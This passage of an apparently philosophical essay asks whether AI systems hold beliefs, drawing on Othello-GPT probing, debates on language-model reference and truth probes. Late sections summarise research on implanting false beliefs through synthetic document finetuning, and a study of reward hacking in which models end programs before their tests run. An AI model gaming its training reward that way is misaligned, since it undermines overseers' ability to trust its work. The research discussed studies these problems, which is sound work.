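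Davidson's argument may also rule out beliefs in small children. In a standard test, a child watches a doll put a marble in a basket and leave, and then sees someone move the marble to a box. Most three-year-olds say the doll will look in the box when she comes back. If this shows that they have no idea of a false belief, Davidson's argument implies that they have no beliefs. Eliza was only a few months older than that when she talked about the statues, though she did find it funny that she could see them, which looks like the kind of surprise Davidson requires. But a two-year-old who goes to the cupboard for a biscuit surely believes there are biscuits in it, whether or not she could pass the test.

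The philosopher Adina Roskies argues that Davidson's argument works only if "the concept of belief" changes meaning from one premise to another. If having the concept means being able to think and talk about beliefs as true or false, it may well require language, but it is hard to see why every believer must have it. Perhaps every believer does have it if it means only being able to respond to one's own errors, but then so may a dog that tries the next tree. Roskies concludes from research on children and animals that, on any single meaning, at least one of the premises is false.

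Dennett's distinction between beliefs and opinions suggests that Davidson may be right about opinions, which are roughly bets that a particular sentence is true. Only creatures with language can have opinions, but most beliefs are not opinions. Dennett also thinks that talking makes our states of mind look more exact than they are. His example is a customer who asks for baked beans and hears the waiter reply, "Yes sir. How many?" The customer can name a number, but it would be a mistake to conclude that he had wanted exactly that many all along. Similarly, a child asked whether clouds are alive may answer with an opinion that is more exact than any belief the child already had about clouds.

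## A network that tracks an Othello board in its own terms

A thermostat has too few states for anyone to say exactly what they are about. A neural network has far more, and researchers can measure and change them. In 2022, one group tested whether a network given only lists of moves in the board game Othello represented the board. They found that it did, but they had described the board in different terms from the network's.

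In Othello, two players take turns putting black or white discs on an eight-by-eight board. The four centre squares start with two discs of each colour, and Black moves first. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A player who can't do this misses a turn. One move can change discs on the far side of the board, so a list of the squares played doesn't directly show what colour each disc is now.

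In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of moves such as "C5, C6, ...", and the network learned only to predict the next move. Nobody gave it the rules or told it which squares are neighbours. In new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

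Memory can't explain this. Black has four possible opening moves, and Li and colleagues trained another network on games that never opened with C5. Its top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time in games it couldn't have seen. But it might have learned many shortcuts from earlier moves to later ones without representing the board, so the researchers had to look inside the network to find out whether it did represent the board.

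### How a probe works

After each move, the network turns the list of moves so far into 512 numbers, which it revises in eight stages called layers. A probe is a small separate program that reads something from these numbers, such as whether square D5 holds a black disc, a white disc or nothing. Researchers train the probe on the numbers from many positions, along with the right answers, then test it on new positions. They use the same method to look for signs of truth and falsehood in chatbots.

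A linear probe scores each possible answer by multiplying each of the 512 numbers by a fixed weight and adding up the results, then outputs the answer with the highest score. A non-linear probe first computes many such sums, replaces the negative ones with zero, and combines the rest using a second set of weights. This lets it detect combinations that no single weighted sum can capture.

A powerful enough probe could recover the list of moves from the network's numbers and work out the board from those moves. Its success would then not show that the network tracks the board, so Li and colleagues tried the same probes on an untrained network.

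The researchers' linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" were wrong at least 20.4% of the time, not much better than the 26.7% error rate on the untrained network. The best non-linear probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time, compared with at least 25.4% on the untrained network. The researchers concluded that the network did represent the board, but not in a simple linear form.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

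Neel Nanda, who studies how neural networks work internally, suspected that the network used a simpler representation. Each layer of a network works largely by weighted sums, so he expected the network to store information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, he describes finding units that became active on every other move. One responded to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 when Black was about to move, and to the reverse when White was. In both cases, the disc on E2 belonged to the player about to move and the disc on D1 belonged to the opponent.

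Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, therefore trained linear probes to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" means belonging to the player about to move. These probes worked almost perfectly. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, probed the same network again, using fewer training positions. The table gives each study's best accuracy, in percent.

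| Probe | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues | Garg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white, empty | 79.6 | 75.0 | 74.5 |
| Non-linear: black, white, empty | 98.3 | 98.7 | 89.2 |
| Linear: mine, yours, empty | not tested | 99.6 | 98.6 |

The first two moves of a game show how the descriptions differ. Letters stand for rows and numbers for columns. Black starts with discs on D4 and E5, and White on D5 and E4. Black plays C5, which traps the white disc on D5 and turns it black. White answers with C6, which traps the same disc diagonally and turns it white again.

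| Position | To move | D4 by colour | D4 by player | D5 by colour | D5 by player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Black | black | mine | white | yours |
| After C5 | White | black | yours | black | yours |
| After C6 | Black | black | mine | white | yours |

The disc on D4 keeps its colour but switches between "mine" and "yours" because the turn changes. The disc on D5 changes colour twice and stays "yours" throughout. After each move, every disc already on the board switches between "mine" and "yours", except those the move flipped. Nanda and colleagues found that the network also linearly represents which discs the latest move flipped.

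Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate one description into the other. "Mine" means black when it is Black's turn and white when it is White's. You can normally work out whose turn it is by counting the moves so far, but this can fail after a missed turn because the lists don't record those.

A linear probe can't make this translation. Leaving out empty squares, suppose that the network has one number *m*, which is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and another number *t*, which is 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. A linear probe for "black" computes *am* + *bt* + *c* with fixed weights *a*, *b* and *c*, and answers "black" if the result is above zero. There are four cases:

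- *m* = 1, *t* = 1: the disc is black, and the score is *a* + *b* + *c*.
- *m* = −1, *t* = −1: the disc is black, and the score is −*a* − *b* + *c*.
- *m* = 1, *t* = −1: the disc is white, and the score is *a* − *b* + *c*.
- *m* = −1, *t* = 1: the disc is white, and the score is −*a* + *b* + *c*.

The scores for the two black cases add up to 2*c*, and so do the scores for the two white cases. To be right every time, the probe would need the first total to be above zero and the second below it, which is impossible because the totals are equal. A non-linear probe can combine the two numbers, and Nanda suspects that the successful one in the 2022 study did so. He also found that a linear probe for black and white works almost perfectly if researchers train and test it only on positions where the same player is about to move.

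Garg calculated that someone who knew only who played on each square and when, and ignored every change of colour, could name the colours correctly about 80% of the time. The linear probe for colours was right 75% of the time, so its score is no evidence that the network keeps track of flipped discs. The probe for "mine" and "yours" was right 98.6% of the time, which is very good evidence that the network does keep track of them.

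### Changing one square

Even a perfect probe shows only that the information is present in the network. A tree's rings carry information about its age, but the tree doesn't use that information. To test whether the network uses its representation of the board, researchers changed the representation and checked whether the predicted moves changed too.

After C5, White is to move and can play C4, C6 or E6. An experimenter could change the network's numbers so that D5 reads as "mine" instead of "yours", while keeping the list of moves played the same. If D5 really held a white disc, White could play B5, C4, D3, E6 or F5. A network that uses its representation of the board should therefore start predicting B5, D3 and F5 and stop predicting C6.

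Li and colleagues tested 1,000 changes of this kind. They adjusted the numbers in small steps until the non-linear probe's output matched the altered board, then compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on that board. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. If its predictions had not changed, the average would have been 2.68. In another 1,000 cases, the altered board could not arise in any legal game, as in the D5 example, and the average was 0.06.

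Nanda and colleagues needed only addition to change how the network represented a square. The weights of their linear probe give one direction each for "mine", "yours" and "empty", and they added one of these to the network's numbers. The network then made an average of 0.10 errors when they had changed a disc's owner and 0.02 when they had removed a disc. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) found in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* that the linear representation affects predictions at certain layers, starting about halfway through the network.

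These results are the main reason to call the network's state belief-like. A belief guides what someone does by combining with her other beliefs, even when it is false. The altered state of D5 has to combine with the states of the squares around it to give the right predictions for several other squares at once. Also, after Li and colleagues altered a disc at one layer, the network sometimes restored it at the next, so they had to repeat the change at later layers. Dennett's improved thermostat could similarly discount a warm strip when its other sensors disagreed.

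### What later studies found

Other networks also represent the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all of them learn the layout of the board and that the features they learn are very similar. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks on variants of the game with different rules. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" worked for every variant, though less well in networks that had learned several variants at once.

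The representation has limits, though. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the thirtieth move, the network often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in the game there are few empty squares and most of them are legal, so shortcuts may be enough. But changing the network's internal board still changed its predictions in these positions, which suggests that it uses both the board and shortcuts. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves is low through most of the game but reaches 7.1% by move 58.

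The kind of games used in training also matters. Li and colleagues trained a second network on only about 140,000 championship games. Its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time, and even non-linear probes misclassified at least 9.4% of the board's squares. Cao and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which a network trained on championship games predicted a move after one opening but not after another that led to the same board. The network trained on random games did not have this fault.

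Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They reasoned that a network with a real model of the game should rely on the board when it learns something new. They gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, trained networks further on a small set of labelled examples, and checked how they labelled other lists of moves. Two lists that lead to the same board should get the same label, and lists that lead to different boards should often get different ones. They scored the networks on each of these, with 1 as perfect and 0 as uninformative.

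A network of the same general type as Othello-GPT scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. An untrained network scored 0.71 and 0.84 on the same examples, so learning Othello had not improved the first score and had lowered the second. In four other types of network, learning Othello raised the first score but also lowered the second.

The networks tended to treat boards alike if the same moves were legal on them. Vafa and colleagues also trained some networks to report the whole board, and these often got discs wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. They conclude that the networks recover just "enough of" the board to find the next moves. They cite earlier work that found an Othello network relies on a "bag of heuristics", meaning many separate rules of thumb.

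This doesn't contradict the experiments in which researchers changed a square. Vafa and colleagues built their own networks and used openings of only ten moves, so their scores don't directly describe Othello-GPT. They also tested what a network relies on when it learns a new task, whereas the earlier experiments tested what it uses to predict moves. A network could compute who owns each disc to find the legal moves, and further training could then draw mainly on the legal moves. Many rules of thumb can also together produce an accurate record of the discs. But people who say that Othello-GPT has a model of the game usually imply that it could use the model for other tasks, and there is little evidence of that.

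### Is it a belief about the board?

Nanda and colleagues write about making the network "believe" in an altered board, but they don't argue that it has beliefs. By McCarthy's criteria, the network has a much better claim to having beliefs than a thermostat does. Its states change with the evidence, combine to produce sensible effects, and can be false. Attributing beliefs to it is also useful, since anyone who knows which discs it registers as "mine" can predict its moves without following millions of calculations.

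By Schwitzgebel's standard, Othello-GPT has only a small part of what belief usually involves. A player who believes that D5 is black will say so, draw it that way, and count it when someone asks who is winning, whereas Othello-GPT only predicts moves. Vafa and colleagues trained their networks to answer other questions about the board, such as which colour has more discs. The networks that relied more on the board in the labelling test tended to learn these tasks better. A network that learned them easily would have more of the dispositions that go with a belief about the board.

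If the network has a belief about D5, "D5 is black" is a poor report of its content. "D5 is yours" is better but needs explaining, because the network predicts both players' moves and so has no side of its own. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) uses the more neutral labels "current" and "opponent". In those terms, the network registers that D5 belongs to the opponent of the player about to move.

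It is doubtful that the state is about discs. A computer generated the 20 million games, so nobody put any discs on a board. The same lists of moves could describe a game with lamps that switch between red and green, and a network trained on them would be no different. Dennett's simple thermostat had the same problem, because it could control a water tank as well as a room. The evidence supports the claim that the network keeps track of which player holds each square and uses this to predict moves. Calling this a belief about an Othello position is reasonable shorthand, as long as nobody assumes the network knows what a disc is or who is winning.

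### When a search finds nothing

If Li and colleagues had tried only linear probes, they might have wrongly concluded that the network had no representation of the board. The linear probes failed because the network grouped the discs differently. Nanda and colleagues say this illustrates the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". Psychologists who asked children only what is "alive" took a similar risk, since many of the children could sort living things correctly by whether they grow or die.

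Nanda avoided this by looking at what made individual units active before choosing his labels. The same approach may help with other networks. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) reports that a network trained on Sudoku represents the groups of cells that the rules constrain, rather than individual cells, which one might expect from Othello. "Mine" and "yours" were easy to put into words once someone had thought of them, but some categories that networks use may not be.

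Researchers still partly choose how to describe what a network represents. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network in which some unit's value is the square of the distance between two objects. One could say that the network represents distance non-linearly, or that it represents squared distance linearly. For Othello there is better evidence for choosing one description, because some parts of the network attend only to the moves of one player or the other, alternating with each turn. One would expect this if the network computed the board in terms of "mine" and "yours".

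The test by Vafa and colleagues avoids part of this problem. It depends only on whether two lists of moves lead to the same board, so the result is the same whether we describe the discs by colour or by player. But the researchers still have to decide in advance what counts as the same state, a limitation they acknowledge. A network that fails the test may be grouping positions in some other way, just as the network they tested grouped positions by which moves were legal.

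A researcher who tries enough different labels with powerful probes will also eventually find something that looks like a representation, even if the network has none. Comparing the network with an untrained one helps guard against this, as does Garg's calculation of what one could predict without tracking any flips. A stronger safeguard is to change the representation and check how the network's predictions change.

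A failed search is better evidence that the network lacks some information if non-linear probes fail too, since they can often recover information stored under other categories. If the best non-linear probe predicted the board no better than a record of who placed each disc, the network probably wouldn't be tracking flipped discs. But if the network still predicted legal moves almost perfectly, it would make more sense to suspect the probe.

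## When a language model says that something is true

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether clouds are alive, and it prints "Clouds are not alive." If an adult said this, we would normally credit her with a true belief about clouds. Before we credit the model with that belief, we need to know whether its words mean what hers do, and whether anything in the model amounts to believing what they mean. Either can be true without the other. A library book may contain the same sentence with its ordinary meaning, but a book has no beliefs. Othello-GPT keeps track of who holds each square, which is at least belief-like, but it never prints a sentence about the board.

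### Ants, a student and a mathematician

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) compares two patterns that look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Ants at a picnic happen to trace one in the sand, and a student called Luke sends the other as a text message. The ants have said nothing, and their pattern refers to nobody. But Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved this, so Luke's "Peano" refers to Peano.

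A model may seem more like the ants. It has learned from text and has never seen a cloud, and nobody can tell from the arrangement of symbols alone what they stand for. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that people can refer to things they have no experience of. Suppose Luke first learned Peano's name from that one false sentence, so the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel instead. His message is still about Peano, because he got the name from people whose use of it traces back to Peano. The words in the text a model learns from have the same kind of history, so on this argument the model's words could refer too. The argument draws on the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam and resembles Burge's argument about arthritis.

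Mandelkern and Linzen hold that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to a community of speakers. They argue that the obvious reasons for denying that it belongs are weak, but they don't claim to have proved that its words refer. They also leave open whether the model itself refers to anything.

They accept that a model may belong to many communities at once, which could make it indeterminate what some of its words refer to. This hardly matters for "Peano" but matters more for "alive", because the training text includes uses of that word by biology teachers, people describing a busy street, and perhaps people who count the sun as alive.

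### Does meaning need an intention?

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a model trained only on text can't learn what words mean. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) reports that they define form as anything observable about language, such as marks or bytes, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate. Bender and Koller imagine a clever octopus that taps the cable between two people stranded on separate islands. It learns to imitate one of them well enough for small talk. But when a bear attacks the other person and she asks how to defend herself with sticks, the octopus can't give a useful answer.

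The example is less persuasive now that chatbots give sensible answers to practical questions like hers. But the definition doesn't depend on the example. If meaning requires an intention to communicate, even excellent advice about bears is meaningless when nobody intends to communicate anything by it.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) makes a similar objection to Mandelkern and Linzen. Kripke himself held that someone who learns a name must intend to use it for the same person as the speaker he got it from. In his example, a man who names his pet aardvark "Napoleon" because he likes the sound doesn't intend this, so his "Napoleon" doesn't refer to the emperor. Luke can intend this even if he knows nothing about Peano, so his case doesn't show that reference is possible without intentions.

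How serious this problem is depends on what the intention involves. A two-year-old who learns the word "Grandpa" has probably never decided whom it should refer to. She just keeps using it as her family does. If that is enough, a model that keeps using "cloud" as people do may satisfy the condition too. If more is required, we have to find out whether the model has intentions, which is no easier than finding out whether it has beliefs.

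A model's words might get their meaning from the people who wrote its training text, in which case the model would need no intentions of its own for its words to mean something. The psychologist Alison Gopnik compares language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call this view bibliotechnism. A photocopy means what the original means, but a model's sentences are often new. Lederman and Mahowald argue that these sentences can also get their meaning from human writers. They start with a simple program that chooses each word by counting which words followed the last few in its training text. The program copies every word from people who meant something by it. A language model also copies its words, and arranges them in ways that depend on what makes human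 text intelligible.

Lederman and Mahowald think that new names are a bigger problem for bibliotechnism. Suppose a woman describes a beetle nobody has named and asks a model for a name. It prints "flickerback", and later "Flickerbacks probably avoid the light." Nobody had used the word for that beetle, so the model had no reference to borrow. A defender of bibliotechnism could say that the word refers to the beetle because the woman accepted it. But Lederman and Mahowald argue that accounting for new names makes bibliotechnism so complicated that it loses its appeal, and that attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to the model explains its behaviour more simply. They count this as evidence that models have such states, at least for anyone who gives some credence to interpretationism, the view that to have beliefs is to be interpretable as having them.

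The beetle is a weak test because the woman supplies so much of the meaning. A better test would be to watch a model write a long program on its own. If the model makes up a name for a quantity and uses it correctly for hundreds of lines, no user has given the name its meaning.

### Six positions

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts the views by two kinds of meaning. Inferential meaning comes from how words relate to one another, as when "car" implies "vehicle". Referential meaning connects words to things. He finds five positions in the literature and adds his own:

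| Do a model's words have meaning? | Who holds this |
|---|---|
| No, the model only handles form | Searle; Bender and Koller |
| They have inferential meaning only | Piantadosi and Hill; Rapaport |
| They also refer, because the model's internal map of words resembles the world's structure | Pavlick; Søgaard in earlier work |
| They also refer, because a chain of use links them to things | Mandelkern and Linzen; Cappelen and Dever |
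| They refer only if the model is a chatbot that has learned from human feedback | Butlin; Mollo and Millière |
| They refer both through the internal map and through the chain of use | Søgaard |

Søgaard thinks we probably shouldn't deny that a language model's words have inferential meaning. A model is too small to memorise most of its training text, so it has to predict missing words in other ways, such as by learning that cars are vehicles.

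Søgaard's evidence for the internal map comes from translation. A network represents each word as a point, with related words near one another. The layouts for two languages are so alike that researchers have matched words with their translations without a dictionary. Others have matched words with representations of images. He calls this weak reference because it connects words to other representations of things, not to the things themselves. The matches with images are better evidence, since matching English words with German ones only relates words to words.

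He objects that a chain of use is too easy to have. A model that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would have the same links to human text as a good model. He also imagines two models that can both complete "Benny slams the ..." with "door". The first relies on a connection between slamming and doors, the second on one between Benny and doors. Their links to the text are identical, but the first seems to understand the sentence better.

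This is a good objection to the claim that the second model understands "slams", but a weaker one to the claim that the model's word refers to slamming. Mrs T no longer knew what assassination was, but her word "assassinated" still had its public meaning.

Søgaard argues against the view that only chatbots' words refer by imagining a model that needed no changes during its training on human feedback. The chatbot would be identical to the model it came from, yet on this view only the chatbot's words would refer. He finds this absurd. Burge and Davidson would accept that the words of identical things can differ in meaning, but it is odd that human feedback should make the difference when it changed nothing in the model.

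In his own view, different words can get their meaning in different ways. He suggests that a model's use of colour words may depend more on its internal map, and its use of proper names more on the chain of use. "Alive" probably depends on both. The chain makes it an English word with a public meaning, and the internal map affects whether the model treats it as implying growth or only activity.

So "Clouds are not alive" plausibly means the same in a chatbot's output as in a textbook. From that we can work out what would make the sentence true, but not whether the model believes it.

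### Four conditions for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that bets can't reveal a language model's beliefs as they can a person's, because the model can't collect its winnings and may not care about money. But researchers can read and change every number inside it. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal representation of truth, a way in which the model marks sentences as true or false and then relies on those marks. They propose four conditions, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

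- **Accuracy**: on subjects that the model should know about, the sentences it marks as true mostly are true.
- **Coherence**: the marks fit together. If the model marks "Paris is in France" as true, it marks "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning makes no difference.
- **Uniformity**: the model marks sentences about cities, numbers and animals in the same way, so that one method can read them all.
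- **Use**: the model relies on the marks, in the way one relies on a belief, to determine what it prints.

Requiring accuracy is a form of interpretive charity. Herrmann and Levinstein prefer it to Lewis's version, which allows the model any errors that its evidence made reasonable, because it is hard to say which falsehoods a model trained on most of the internet ought to believe. They apply the requirement only to some subjects, just as an interpreter of a foreign speaker starts with remarks about whether it is raining rather than about monetary policy.

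One suggested way to test whether a model uses an internal mark of truth is to change the mark and check the effect. For example, a model is asked whether someone going out in the rain should take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and it recommends the umbrella. Researchers then push its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably relying on that state.

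### A probe that gets "not" backwards

A probe can do well on some of these conditions and fail others. Imagine that part of a network registers only whether the main words of a sentence go together. "Dogs" and "alive" go together, and "clouds" and "alive" do not. Researchers train a probe on simple sentences without "not", and it learns to read this signal:

| Sentence | Correct label | Do the main words go together? | Probe's answer |
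|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs are alive | true | yes | true |
| Clouds are alive | false | no | false |
| Dogs are not alive | false | yes | true |
| Clouds are not alive | true | no | false |

The probe is perfectly accurate on the first two sentences, which are the only kind it was trained on. It could be equally accurate on sentences about cities and numbers, which would count towards uniformity. The network may also use the signal, because information about which words go together helps predict text. But the probe labels both "Clouds are alive" and "Clouds are not alive" as false. These labels are incoherent, so the signal can't be what the model believes.

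Real probes have failed in a similar way. Herrmann and Levinstein describe their earlier tests of a probe that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained on sentences without negations. Its accuracy on a set of common facts dropped from over 80% to between 40% and 60% after they added negated sentences, even when the probe had trained on some other negated sentences.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) disputes their conclusion, suggesting that a probe's success with negation depends more on the language model than on the probe. It compared models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. However, it counts any probe that does better than chance as successful, which is a low standard for finding out what a model believes.

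A probe's results also depend on which layer it is trained on. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained linear probes at every layer of a 32-layer model on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France." From the fourth layer on, the probes were almost perfect on new sentences of that kind. On negated sentences, the probes from layers 4 to 10 classified nearly every sentence backwards, as in the table. Probes from the middle layers classified both kinds well. Perhaps the early layers encode which words go together but do not yet account for "not". If so, the earlier failures are weaker evidence about what the whole model represents than they seemed.

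Uniformity is harder to establish. Poulis and colleagues found that probes could detect the truth of simple facts in earlier layers than the truth of sums, and that asking the model to judge whether a sentence was correct changed how it represented truth. Herrmann and Levinstein allow for a more complicated method in which we look in different places for different sentences, provided we know in advance where to look.

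### Truth, or what people say?

To train a probe, researchers need sentences whose truth or falsity is undisputed. Herrmann and Levinstein warn that the probe may therefore detect something other than truth, such as whether most Westerners believe a sentence or whether it is easy to check online. "Paris is in France" is true and has both of these other properties, so a probe that detects any of the three will label it correctly.

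Common false claims can show whether a probe detects what people say or what the model takes to be true. Many people say that Napoleon was unusually short, but he was about average height for a Frenchman of his time. If a probe labels "Napoleon was unusually short" as true, either it detects what people say, or it detects what the model takes to be true and the model has this false belief. If the model also gives his height correctly and says that this was about average, it probably doesn't have the false belief, so the probe probably detects what people say.

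The four conditions don't easily rule out a probe that detects what people say. Common opinion is fairly accurate and fairly coherent, and it covers every subject. Using it also helps a model predict human text, because the next word in an article about Napoleon often depends on what the writer thought. So the best tests of use are tasks where common opinion doesn't help. Whether a computer program runs, for example, doesn't depend on what people say about it. If changing the marks makes the model worse at writing programs but no worse at predicting what people will say, the marks probably have to do with truth.

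The labels also assume that the model's words mean what ours do. Suppose that a model uses "alive" for anything active, and that a probe trained on facts about cities classifies "Rivers are alive" as a sentence the model treats as true. This result doesn't show that the model has a false belief about rivers, because it doesn't establish what the model means by the sentence. Davidson's interpreter could similarly know that a speaker holds "Es regnet" true before knowing what it means. To find out what the model believes about rivers, a researcher would have to test related sentences, such as "Rivers need food" and "Rivers can die", and watch what the model does with the answers.

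### Cakes at 450 degrees

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to give a model false beliefs and then measured how deeply the model held them. They used 24 false claims of four kinds. Some were about events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join BRICS in January 2025. Some were plausible claims about earlier events, such as that the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour. Others were subtle technical errors, such as that Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane. The rest were plainly false, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

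The researchers compared three ways of implanting a fact: stating it persuasively in the model's instructions, editing the part of the network associated with it, and training the model further on documents written as if it were true. For the last method, synthetic document finetuning, another model wrote 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other texts for each fact. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

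One of the false facts was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test how widely models applied it, the researchers asked them for code for a smart oven, safety rules for a bakery kitchen, and an estimate of what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment, among other things. The instructions and the documents both got models to apply most of the false facts in tasks like these, but editing the network did not.

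The two successful methods gave different results in tests of robustness. The researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find errors in a text that assumed the false fact, and had another model argue against the fact over four turns. A model that had only read the fact in its instructions often gave it up, while one trained on the documents usually kept it unless the fact was plainly false. Letting the model reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens (words or parts of words), made almost no difference.

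To test internal similarity, the researchers trained a probe on 200 true and false statements about other subjects. With either method, the probe usually labelled the implanted statement as true and the real fact as false. The model that was only given the implanted statement in its instructions passed this test even though it abandoned the statement under pressure, so a probe's result alone is weak evidence of a settled belief.

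A harder test used a smaller model with 20 false and 20 true implanted facts, along with 20 facts it already knew. The researchers trained a probe to find any difference between true and false facts, each time leaving out one fact and testing the probe on it. The probe recognised most of the false facts, but missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Its success doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the facts it recognised, because the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected traces of that.

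The researchers ask about consequences to measure how deep the model's belief goes, but the answers also help to show what it believes, as they did when psychologists asked whether clouds grow. If the model's "450°F" now means what we mean by "350°F", it should also get the boiling point of water wrong in Fahrenheit, and it will have no reason to expect a bakery's ovens to wear out faster. If it still gives 212°F for boiling water but expects more wear on the ovens, it has a false belief about baking and uses "°F" as we do.

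The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text. On Schwitzgebel's account, this model is in between believing the law and not believing it.

### What later experiments add

Synthetic document finetuning needs a new round of training for each set of facts. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to believe whatever fact they put in a marked place in its instructions. They trained it on documents about many facts, putting the relevant fact in that place each time, and then tested it on new facts. They counted an answer as showing belief only if it relied on the fact and neither the answer nor the model's written reasoning mentioned the instructions. On simple questions, the rate of such answers rose from 0.09 for the original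 model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

The model abandoned the fact under pressure more often than models trained on documents about that particular fact. Sutradhar and Roger also looked for words such as "false" and "wrong" in its internal activity while it answered. These were much rarer than in the original model, which suggests that it was not silently rejecting the fact.

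They then rewarded the model for relying on the fact without mentioning the instructions. Its score rose on some tests, but they point out that the model may only have learned not to mention where the fact came from. Passing a test of belief is weaker evidence of belief if the model was trained to pass it. Similarly, a child saying that clouds are not alive is weaker evidence that she believes it if her parents coached her to say it.

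One of their false facts was that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. A model that repeats this and recommends warm clothes for the altitude may have a false belief about New York, or may be using the name for an imaginary city. If it still places the Statue of Liberty and Wall Street there, the belief is more plausibly about New York. If it no longer associates the name with anything else about New York, the name more plausibly refers to an imaginary city, just as someone who says that yawls nest on cliffs probably means a bird by "yawl" and not a boat.

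In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) give a reason to doubt that passing these tests is enough. They studied reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward without doing the task, for example by ending a program before the tests of its code can run. Models that learn to do this can start to misbehave in other ways. Telling the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable in that setting can prevent the other misbehaviour. Jose and Stastny tried to get the same result in advance by training a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour.

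The model passed tests like those of Slocum and colleagues. It spoke well of reward hacking and defended it when challenged. But after it learned to hack, it misbehaved more than models that had never read the documents. Its misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models. If it had believed that reward hacking was acceptable, we would have expected learning to hack to worsen its behaviour less.

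The researchers had more success when their documents created a new association instead of overriding an old one. Their result may not extend to cakes, since a view about what is acceptable differs from a belief about oven temperatures. It does add a useful test: a belief should affect what the believer learns next, as well as the answers it gives now. Vafa and colleagues applied a similar test to Othello networks.

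### How sure is the model?

Researchers also say that a model is 95% confident of something. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that most of them mean this literally. They think it plausible that models have degrees of confidence but that the evidence is inconclusive, and they doubt the usual ways of measuring them:

- **Ask for a number.** The model prints "95%", but chance affects which words it prints, and it might have printed "90%" instead.
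- **Ask many times.** If the model answers "David Fincher" in 95 of 100 trials when asked who directed *Fight Club*, researchers infer a confidence of about 95%.
- **Read the probability of the next word.** Researchers look at how likely the network makes "True" after "Fincher directed *Fight Club*. True or false?" But this is a probability for a word, and it is unclear how to get from it to confidence in what the sentence says.

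Repeated trials are sensitive to a setting called temperature, which the user chooses. The network gives each possible next word a score. If only "True" and "False" are possible, with scores *a* and *b*, the probability of "True" at temperature *T* is

e^(*a*/*T*) / (e^(*a*/*T*) + e^(*b*/*T*)).

Suppose that *a* is 1.1 and *b* is 0. The probability of "True" is 75% at a temperature of 1, 90% at 0.5, and 63% at 2. The network is the same in all three cases, so these probabilities can't all match its confidence. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, usually 1, and choosing each word with exactly the probability the network gives it. This removes the distortion, but they still see no established reason why the spread of answers should match the model's confidence.

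*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) is more optimistic. It treats a belief as a hidden quantity that any single answer reflects imperfectly, and tests whether estimating that quantity helps predict what a model will do in new decision problems. It concludes that the estimates do help for highly capable models, and that the probabilities these models state are fairly good measurements of the hidden quantity. This answers part of Keeling and Street's worry, since a noisy report can still be informative. But it doesn't show that the hidden quantity is the same kind of state as human confidence, and Keeling and Street think researchers are claiming that it is.

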